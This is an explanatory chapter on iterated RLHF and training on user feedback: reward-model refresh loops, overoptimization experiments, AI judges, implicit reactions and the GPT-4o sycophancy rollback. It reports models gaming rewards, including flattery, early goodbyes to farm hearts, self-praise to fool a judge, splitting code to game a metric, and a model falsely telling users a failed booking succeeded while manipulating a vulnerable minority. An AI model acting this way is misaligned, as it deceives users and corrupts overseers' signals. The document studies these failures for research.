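In the earlier example, policy training raised the share of answers padded with invented quotations from one in a million to half of the policy's output. Raters had probably never seen such an answer before. If the developer now collects 100,000 new comparisons of this policy's responses, about 75,000 will include at least one padded answer. Raters who dislike the padding will choose the unpadded response when there is one, and a reward model trained on their choices should stop overrating padded answers. Repeating RLHF this way, with new labels each time, is called iterated RLHF.

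### The steps of a round

1. The latest policy produces two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Raters pick the better response in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new labels with those from earlier rounds, or keeps only the new ones.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on these labels.
5. The developer trains a new policy against that reward model, starting from either the original policy or the latest one.

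The new policy then supplies the responses for the next round.

Like a lender that retrains on its own loans, this loop corrects overestimates much better than underestimates. Responses that the reward model overrates become common and get labeled, while those it underrates become too rare for raters to correct the mistake. Suppose that one in a thousand of the original policy's responses is of a type that is as good as the rest, but the reward model scores it one point too low. The first 200,000 responses contain about 200 of this type. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective cuts the type's share to about one in 22 million, so there is less than a 1% chance that the next 200,000 responses contain even one.

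### Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

Bai, Jones and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. They therefore used their best policies to collect more comparisons, mixed these with the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

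They also tested whether the new labels helped only by making the dataset larger. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each using about 44,000 comparisons. One used only comparisons from the first stage of data collection. The other used an equal mix of those, comparisons of responses selected by a reward model, and comparisons from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number. But the reward models still weren't fully reliable after iteration, since their predictions didn't match crowdworkers' ratings of the policies.

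Meta followed a similar procedure for its Llama 2 chat models. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe collecting more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions. They warn that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it never sees the latest policy's outputs. Meta also kept about 1.5 million public comparisons in the training data throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

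At first, Meta fine-tuned each version of Llama 2-Chat only on the best responses from the version before. Version 3 improved overall but became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best responses from all earlier rounds fixed this, but they give no figures.

### What developers do now

Meta later ran a slower loop, with a new version about once a month, for the social chatbots that play invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model. For each one, annotators compared responses to recent conversations, and the developers retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and finished with reinforcement learning.

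Their results show how quickly a reward model can go out of date. This table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model picked the response annotators preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model's latest labels | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
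| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each reward model did well on the batches it was trained on but much worse on the next one. Adding newer labels hardly affected accuracy on older batches, which supports keeping old labels. The users' conversations and the product's features were also changing between batches, so the drop doesn't come only from changes in the policy's responses.

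Retraining the reward model didn't prevent overoptimization either. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. When Meta tested version 12 on real users, one of the two engagement measures barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. They based this limit on a handful of releases with one clear failure, so it may not suit other systems.

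Nie and colleagues also trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning on two different sets of prompts. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% deeper engagement than training on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a chat, the model's past replies are part of the next prompt, so a new policy changes the prompts as well as the responses.

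Other developers do not use such a loop. *Command A* (2025) describes alternating between offline preference tuning and online RLHF, which Cohere found helped limit exploitation of the reward model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the policy generates new responses throughout reinforcement learning, but an existing public reward model scores all of them. Collecting no new human labels is cheaper, but it leaves the reward model's errors uncorrected.

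### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Company reports rarely compare ways of running the loop. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares several in a controlled experiment. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. In each round, it labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran four rounds of each method, with eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four seeds.

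The KL penalty was very weak. With β = 0.0001, the penalty for moving 200 nats from the starting policy was only 0.02 points of reward, so the policies could move far enough to overoptimize badly.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, all the methods that restarted from the original policy kept positive gold scores even at high divergences, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Gains were small after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

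Average scores can hide errors on the few responses that a reward model scores highest, and these responses matter most in policy training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the responses in the training data.

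#### Old labels and old reward models

The researchers tried keeping only the latest 1,000 labels, pooling the labels from all rounds, and drawing a sample from all rounds that was no larger than a single batch. Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did only slightly better than the latest labels alone.

This suggests that pooling helped mainly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. When the amount of data was the same, including older labels made little difference. The small dataset may also have contributed to the collapse in round one, since reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance in the 2022 experiments on overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 labels from the original policy, which would have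 separated the benefit of newer responses from that of more labels. The comparison by Bai and colleagues is better evidence that newer responses help.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also reports that its policy did better with a reward model trained on both the first round's preference data and newer comparisons than with one trained on either alone.

A developer can combine the reward models from all rounds instead of pooling the labels. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, using the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters to make a single model. With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest performed almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round. Both of these methods require running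 every old reward model during policy training, so they need more computation with each round.

#### Restarting or continuing

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When they sampled labels the same way but restarted each time, the policy improved in every round, so the failure came from continuing. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to the policy's loss of variety, which limits how much further training can improve it.

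They also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Results improved steadily, and more so with the larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. Restarting has a drawback too, because it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds, except what the reward model has learned from the labels.

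Continuing without restarting doesn't always fail. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model with 9 billion parameters, again with a large reward model in place of raters. One of their methods, similar to the best one in Wolf and colleagues' study, pools all the labels after every 25,600 new ones and restarts both the reward model and the policy. Another never restarts, and updates both models after every 64 labels.

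Earlier methods of this second kind improved for a while and then became much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal, which was otherwise the estimated chance that a response beats its alternative, minus one half. Without the constant, a response with a 60% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.1, and one with a 40% chance gets −0.1. Frequent updates may also have helped, since a policy has little time to exploit an error in the reward model when it trains on only 64 labels between updates. Wolf and colleagues' policies, by contrast, trained for 6,000 steps against a fixed reward model.

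#### What a gold reward model leaves out

Wolf and colleagues' gold reward model applies the same standard in every round, and the experiment treats its scores as the truth, so no response can get a mistaken score. The instructions also come from the same dataset each time. The study therefore can't test the effects of changes in raters' judgments, only those of changes in the policy's outputs. If human raters began to favor confident but false answers, for example, their new labels would train the reward model to score such answers higher, and further rounds could make the problem worse.

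### Would the reward model settle down?

Wolf and colleagues explain in an appendix that iterated RLHF is a form of performative prediction. The reward model, with parameters φ, is the predictive model. The distribution map D(φ) gives the prompts and responses that result from training a policy against that reward model. A reward model is performatively stable if a developer could train a policy against it, collect labels on the policy's responses, retrain the reward model on those labels, and get the same reward model.

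Wolf and colleagues infer that a policy would not overoptimize a stable reward model. This is reasonable if the reward model can fit the labels accurately. But a small reward model might fit the labels as well as its size allows and still overrate some of the policy's responses. A stable reward model may also underrate good responses that the policy no longer produces, since these are missing from D(φ).

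The definition assumes that the responses depend only on the current reward model. This is roughly true if each policy starts from the same original model. If training continues from the latest policy, the responses also depend on earlier reward models. Pooling labels also departs from the theory, because each new reward model is trained on responses from every round. The two choices that worked best in the experiment, pooling and restarting, therefore don't quite match the repeated retraining that the convergence theorem covers.

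The theorem also requires that a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data. Policy training can break this condition. Suppose that the original policy gives responses A and B half the time each, and that retraining changes the reward model from scoring A 0.0005 points higher to scoring B 0.0005 points higher. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, A's share changes as follows:

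| KL penalty | A's share before retraining | A's share after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| β = 0.0001, as in the experiment | 99.3% | 0.7% |

With a weak penalty, almost all the probability goes to whichever response scores higher, so a tiny change in the scores can switch which response the policy favors. Real training may stop well before it reaches this solution, but Wolf and colleagues conclude that the map from reward models to responses generally doesn't meet the theorem's condition. A stronger penalty would make the map less sensitive, but each round would bring a smaller improvement.

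Retraining could still converge without the theorem's guarantee. The small gains after round three are consistent with this, but four rounds are too few to show that the reward model had stopped changing. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a reward model that judges generated images. Retraining it on output from the latest version of the generator improved it in each round, but the gains became marginal after several rounds.

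### Training that accounts for the next reward model

Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the responses that training encourages will become data for the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) work out what changes if policy training accounts for this effect. They treat each round as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the new labels.

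In a simplified version, raters give each response a true score U instead of comparing pairs. If the reward model's score is r, the missing term is approximately

−(r − U) × (how strongly the response's score reacts to training on it).

This term lowers the reward for responses that the reward model overrates and raises it for those it underrates. Without it, the policy favors overrated responses. Gauthier and colleagues call it *alignment collapse* when retraining on these responses then reinforces the reward model's errors.

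Even accurate labels can reinforce an error. In the researchers' small simulation, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's true preferences and so could not fit all the labels at once. Increasing the model's capacity substantially improved ordinary iterated RLHF, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that larger reward models did better.

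Developers don't know U, so the researchers estimate the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered a response's score from 8 to 7, they assume the score is still too high and subtract a penalty.

They tested this with a language model of about a billion parameters over 500 short rounds. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the corrected model's answers to 817 questions with those of a model trained in the ordinary way. There were 374 ties, and the corrected model won 54.6% of the remaining comparisons. A version that used the simulated rater's true preferences in the correction won 63.2%, but a developer would not have that information during training, so the 54.6% is more relevant. Neither figure shows that the ordinary model got worse from round to round, so the test supports the correction more directly than the theory of collapse. The researchers describe it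 as a proof of concept.

### When a model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use an *AI judge*, a language model that compares or grades responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a training loop with an AI judge. The current policy produces two responses, one model writes criteria for judging them, and another picks the better response. The policy then trains on this choice using DPO, and the process repeats.

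New labels from human raters can correct the reward model's mistakes, but labels from an AI judge can only move the policy closer to responses the judge scores highly. If the policy and the judge make the same mistake, more rounds won't reveal it. Shared mistakes are most likely in *self-rewarding* training, where the policy judges its own responses.

The simplest kind of self-rewarding training samples many answers to the same question from a model and rewards the most common one. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, so the wrong answer gets a reward of 1 and the right one gets 0. With β = 1 and each round starting from the latest policy, the exact solution raises the wrong answer's share to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same procedure would have made the model almost always right. A model that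 always gives the same answer is stable under this training, whether the answer is right or wrong.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyzes this process mathematically and lists several recent experiments in which it occurred. In one, by He and colleagues, rewards without outside labels pushed a model toward the answers it had favored at the start. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, self-rewarding models all came to give the same trivial answers.

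*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) supports repeated rounds by proving that they can overcome a poor starting model that would probably make a single round fail. As the model rewards its own high-confidence outputs, the effect of the poor start shrinks exponentially and training approaches a stable point. But a model can be confident and wrong, as in the example with the 60% majority, so stable training doesn't guarantee correct answers.

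A separate judge can also have weaknesses that the policy learns to exploit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, with an AI judge scoring the predictions. The developers warn that the model can learn to praise its own prediction, which raises the score without making the prediction more accurate. They gave no credit for self-praise in parts of the output that have a definite right answer, and clearly marked for the judge which text was the prediction. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) notes that a model writing its own grading criteria could choose trivial ones, so its training also scores answers against criteria from an outside dataset.

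Retraining the judge may not solve the problem if the new data come from the same narrow setting. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied this in self-driving, using a learned critic to choose which of a driving model's proposed plans the model should train on. In the cities the critic had learned from, its choices scored slightly better than the driving model's own. In Boston, which was not in the critic's training data, its choices scored worse than the model's, and its false-positive rate rose from 16% to 38%. Retraining the critic during the loop left it even worse at ranking Boston plans than it was at the start. Most of these problems would not have shown up in tests in the original cities.

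Developers can reduce the risk by using several judges and some human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the source of the public reward model used for Rufus-Air, did both. Several language models labeled each pair of responses after seeing similar pairs that people had labeled, and the developers combined their answers to limit the bias of any single model. Combining answers doesn't remove errors that all the models share, so the developers also checked the results against a separate set of human labels after each round.

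AI judges can agree with people about whether training has helped. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) asked four AI judges and a group of people to compare a trained policy with the model it started from, without telling the people which was which. By majority vote, the AI judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. The people preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and reported more ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won 83% of the AI judges' comparisons and 85% of the people's. The test was small, and the people were not experts. It also compared only two versions of the model, so it could have missed errors that build up over many rounds.

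## Training on reactions from users

Paid raters judge every pair of responses that a developer gives them. Chatbot users can also supply labels, by pressing a thumbs-up button or adding a heart emoji, at almost no cost to the developer, but most users never do. Feedback from users is therefore selected twice, first by the model, which determines the response a user sees, and then by the user, who decides whether to react to it.

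In some products, the model also determines whether the user sees anything. Cursor Tab, which suggests code while a programmer types, handles more than 400 million requests a day but shows a suggestion only when it is confident enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. If the model holds back a good suggestion, the user can't accept or reject it, so that mistake produces no feedback to train on.

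A user who doesn't react may still be unhappy. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, from users who had agreed to share their logs. They found only 65 dislikes, but 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. Some people repeat a question for reasons other than dissatisfaction, but if only one in 100 of these 15,110 messages came from a dissatisfied user, that would still be more than twice the number of dislikes.

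### Approval and the decision to react

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write a recorded reaction as a product:

Y = Y* · T.

Y* is 1 if the user approves of the response, and T is 1 if the user is willing to react. Y, the recorded reaction, is 1 only if both are true. The paper's main example of a reaction is copying the response, but the formula also fits a heart or a thumbs-up.

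Suppose that users approve of 60% of responses and are willing to react 10% of the time, whatever they think of the response. Out of 1,000 responses, the formula gives four groups:

| Group | Y* | T | Y | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves and reacts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Approves but doesn't react | 1 | 0 | 0 | 540 |
| Disapproves, but would have reacted to a good response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
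| Disapproves and wouldn't have reacted anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

The last three groups look identical in the data. Users approved of 540 of the 940 responses that got no reaction, but a developer who treats no reaction as disapproval would estimate the approval rate at 6%. A lender knows which applicants have no label, but this developer can't tell whether a zero means a bad response or a missing label. Medical records that list untested patients as healthy have the same problem.

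A thumbs-down button removes some of this ambiguity. Users who press either button show whether they approved, and responses without a reaction have no label. This is closer to the ordinary selective labels problem, though the labels are probably missing not at random, because people with strong feelings may be more likely to react.

If all approving users reacted equally often, a model trained on recorded reactions would underestimate approval but could still rank responses correctly. The ranking can fail when some responses attract more reactions than others. In general,

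recorded reaction rate = approval rate × share of approving users who react.

Suppose that 90% of users approve of a technical explanation, and 0.1% of those react. Only 60% approve of a warm farewell, but 0.4% of those react. The recorded reaction rates are 0.09% for the explanation and 0.24% for the farewell, so a reward model trained on them would score the farewell higher.

### Meta's Love reactions

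*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested training on user reactions with users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a response to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of the model's messages.

The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations don't show that responses that earn hearts cause users to return.

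To train a reward model, the researchers collected a million examples and labeled each one 1 if the response had received a Love reaction and 0 if it hadn't. They included extra positive examples so that 10% of the data had a Love reaction. The other 90% counted as negatives, whether users had disliked the response or just hadn't reacted.

Users also see one response at a time, so their reactions don't directly compare two answers to the same prompt. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept only one response from each pair in a public preference dataset and labeled it as good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels picked the preferred response only about 3% less accurately than one trained on pairs. But every response had a correct label, so the experiment didn't test the effect of users who don't react.

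The reward model predicted reactions well, with an AUROC of 0.85 on later conversations. The researchers also used it to score the responses of ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when real users tried each version. None of the ten had been trained directly to get Love reactions.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same weights on helpfulness and safety (0.7 and 0.3) but different weights on predicted Love reactions. They randomly assigned each user to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

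| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received about 1,280 Love reactions per million prompts, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The evidence for the moderate version is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, but Meta randomized users, who may have sent several prompts each.

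Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are not meaningful because only differences between reward scores are. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.07 points below the baseline would win about 48% of comparisons against one with the baseline score, and a response that scores 0.25 points below would win about 44%. The aggressive version's loss is therefore noticeable but not drastic.

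The Love reward model also gave lower scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that turns down their request. Filtering the training data with a simple safety classifier hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the lower scores. Safety violations still rose by more than one percentage point in both versions trained for Love reactions.

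These versions became more cheerful, and their extra reactions came mostly from role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. When one user greeted the model, it replied that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every message, with lines such as "Bye! Sending love!". Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. An early goodbye therefore resembles the messages that get hearts, but it doesn't improve the conversation.

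But the goodbyes can't explain most of the increase. If an extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to receive a Love reaction, the total number of Love reactions would rise by only about 2%. Much of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, which some users may have preferred. The live test can't show whether they did, since it measured only recorded reactions. The 28% increase could mean that users approved of more responses, that approving users reacted more often, or both.

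The correlation of 0.95 has the same limitation, because it shows that the reward model can predict how many hearts a chatbot will get, not how good the chatbot's answers are. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they recommend using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

### Estimating approval from silence

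Wang and colleagues propose a correction called ImplicitRM, which attaches two small networks to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. For each prompt and response, one network estimates the approval rate, a, and the other estimates the reaction rate, t.

Training repeats three steps:

1. If a user reacted, the method counts the response as approved.
2. If the user didn't react, the method uses the current estimates to divide the response among the three silent groups. The chance that the user approved is a(1 − t) / (1 − at).
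3. The method trains the approval network on these partial labels, and trains the reaction network in the same way on the estimated chance that the user was willing to react.

With a = 0.6 and t = 0.1, a silent response counts as 57% approved, which matches the 540 out of 940 in the table of groups. Ordinary training would count it as 0% approved.

The researchers tested this on three public datasets in which every response already had a rating. They divided the ratings into good and bad at the median, simulated users' reactions and hid the ratings during training. They then compared the estimates with the true labels of separate test responses. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those labels that each method explained:

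| Dataset | Silence treated as disapproval | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from not treating silence as disapproval, and several older methods also avoid doing this. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over the ordinary approach was about 0.65 when 10% of approved responses got a reaction and 0.10 when 90% did. Some competing methods use inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to examples that were less likely to enter the data.

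Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter model gave a safe response 92.6% of the time with ImplicitRM and 83.8% when training had treated silence as disapproval. An AI judge decided which responses were safe. The test counted any refusal of a harmful request as a success, so it couldn't show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless ones.

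### Why reactions alone can't reveal approval

The researchers prove that their training objective is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would calculate from users' true approval. But the proof assumes that the method already has the correct probability of each group. Knowing these probabilities requires knowing the approval rate, which the method is meant to estimate.

Recorded reactions determine only the product of two rates: how often users approve of a response, and how often they react when they approve. Suppose that 6% of responses of a certain kind get a reaction. Users might approve of 60% of the responses and react to 10% of those, approve of 10% and react to 60% of those, or approve of only 6% and react to all of those. All three explanations fit the data equally well, however many responses the developer collects.

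Training doesn't resolve this either. If the networks start with an approval rate of 60% and a reaction rate of 10%, the new approval estimate is the 6% who reacted plus 57% of the 94% who didn't, which is 60% again. If they start with the rates swapped, the same calculation gives 10%. Apart from the effect of a small constant that ImplicitRM adds to its formulas, training leaves any pair of rates whose product is 6% unchanged.

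The two networks also have the same design, and their training objectives mirror each other. Swapping their estimates would not change how well they fit the data, so the recorded reactions don't determine which network has learned approval. If both estimates started at 50%, they would settle at about 24.5%.

A developer therefore needs a further assumption or outside information. For example, it could assume that users approve of nearly every response of one kind. The recorded reaction rate for that kind would then show how often approving users react. That rate would apply to other responses only if approving users reacted to them equally often, which a survey of users who hadn't reacted could test.

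ImplicitRM's good results don't remove the problem, because the simulated users were simpler than real ones. The method's derivation assumes that among responses with the same features, approval and willingness to react are unrelated. The simulation violated this assumption, because users were certain to react if they approved but had a 50% chance of being willing to react if they didn't.

This mismatch does little harm by itself. Only approving users can produce a recorded reaction, so the formula for the chance that a silent user approved still holds if t instead means the share of *approving* users who react.

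A more serious limitation is that this share was the same for every response. All approving users reacted at first, and the researchers then hid some reactions at random to reach a chosen rate. The recorded reactions were therefore too few but still proportional to approval. With enough data, even a model that treated silence as disapproval should have ranked the responses correctly, although it would have underestimated approval. R² penalizes such underestimates even when the ranking is right.

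The simulation thus left out the situation Wang and colleagues designed the method for, in which users often copy good factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation. They report worse results when they froze the reaction network, and take this as evidence that reaction rates differed between responses. But a network frozen at the wrong rate would do worse even if the true rate were constant. The results support correcting for false negatives much more strongly than they support the claim that the method removed selection bias.

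The formula assumes that a reaction always signals approval, but Hong and colleagues note that people may share a response to complain about it. Even a perfect estimate of approval might not be enough, because users can sincerely approve of a response that is false or bad for them.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. The models learned to deceive and manipulate users to get better ratings. For example, one model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful behavior, the model learned to recognize them and treated everyone else normally. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity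 often showed little change. The study shows that such training can produce targeted harm, but because no real users took part, it doesn't show how likely that harm is in a real product.

Volunteered feedback could increase the influence of such a minority. If 2% of users reacted 20 times as often as everyone else, they would supply 29% of all reactions.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

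OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment, and it didn't test the update without the ratings.

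OpenAI's tests did not prevent the update's release. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. In an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one partly measured what training had rewarded. If users like flattery, flattery will improve both the reward and the test result.

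In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The two explanations are compatible, since a thumbs-up records a reaction to one response and can't show whether advice turned out well weeks later. Users' preferences may also change in the meantime.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users in the A/B test preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the update went too far in validating users and keeping them talking. After the release, OpenAI's staff concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

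The investigation also gives a reason to think the new reward didn't cause all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that version was one of the last couple of updates, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. A reward added in April can't explain behavior that was already present in March, although OpenAI may have used thumbs ratings in other ways before.

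It is also unclear how much of the problem came from selection. Flattery may have made users who liked a response more likely to press thumbs-up, or users may have preferred flattering responses. Correcting for who reacts would help only in the first case, because if most users approve of flattery, a complete set of ratings would still reward it.

### How developers use reactions now

Meta's later work on its character chatbots was more cautious. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several kinds of user behavior, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions agreed well with a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. The researchers still judged such predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

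- Users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The predictor therefore favored long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The researchers connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore do well by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of judging the response.
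- The predictor paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Three of these concern when and where people react, which T represents in the formula. The long answers and flattering farewells also look like the behavior of a model that learned to attract reactions instead of approval. Nie and colleagues now use the predictions only to help rank candidate responses when choosing examples for fine-tuning. This limits how strongly training can optimize for the predictions, but doesn't remove their biases.

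Developers can also look for feedback in what users write after a model responds. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took such feedback from two large collections of conversations. In training, they used both the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, and whether it was positive or negative. This improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

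Developers could also fill in missing reactions by having a language model judge whether users were satisfied. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,000 responses that users had received well and 1,000 that they had received badly. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89% of the good responses but only 62% of the bad ones. A reward model trained on users' feedback recognized 82% and 72%, respectively. All 26 models were better at recognizing good responses than bad ones, so their judgments would probably overstate satisfaction. The test also included only users who had given some sign of what they thought, so accuracy could differ for those who gave none.

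Some products can record what users do with a response, which doesn't require users to volunteer an opinion. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company tries to train each version only on data from that version, because older data would increase the risk of overoptimization. It still warns that models readily learn to earn a reward without doing the work well, for example by splitting code into needlessly small functions to improve a measure of complexity.

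## When model outputs change the people who judge them

Suppose a developer asks a group of raters to compare responses A and B every year. In the first year half of them choose A, and a few years later 89% do. The two texts are the same, so the raters must have changed. If the language model outputs they saw in the meantime changed them, the labels are performative, like loan outcomes when a high interest rate causes borrowers to default. Filling in missing labels would not help, because the raters labeled the pair every year.

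RLHF normally assumes that a model's outputs don't change the people who judge them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace this assumption to reinforcement learning's origins in control problems, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. They point out that people's preferences constantly change with experience.

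A model can affect a rater's judgment in two ways. A wrong response may sound right and fool the rater into giving a label they would take back after a proper check. Or the model may change the rater's opinions or tastes, in which case checking would not restore the old label.

### Approval without correctness

The best-known evidence that RLHF can train models to fool raters comes from an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged the outputs of language models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

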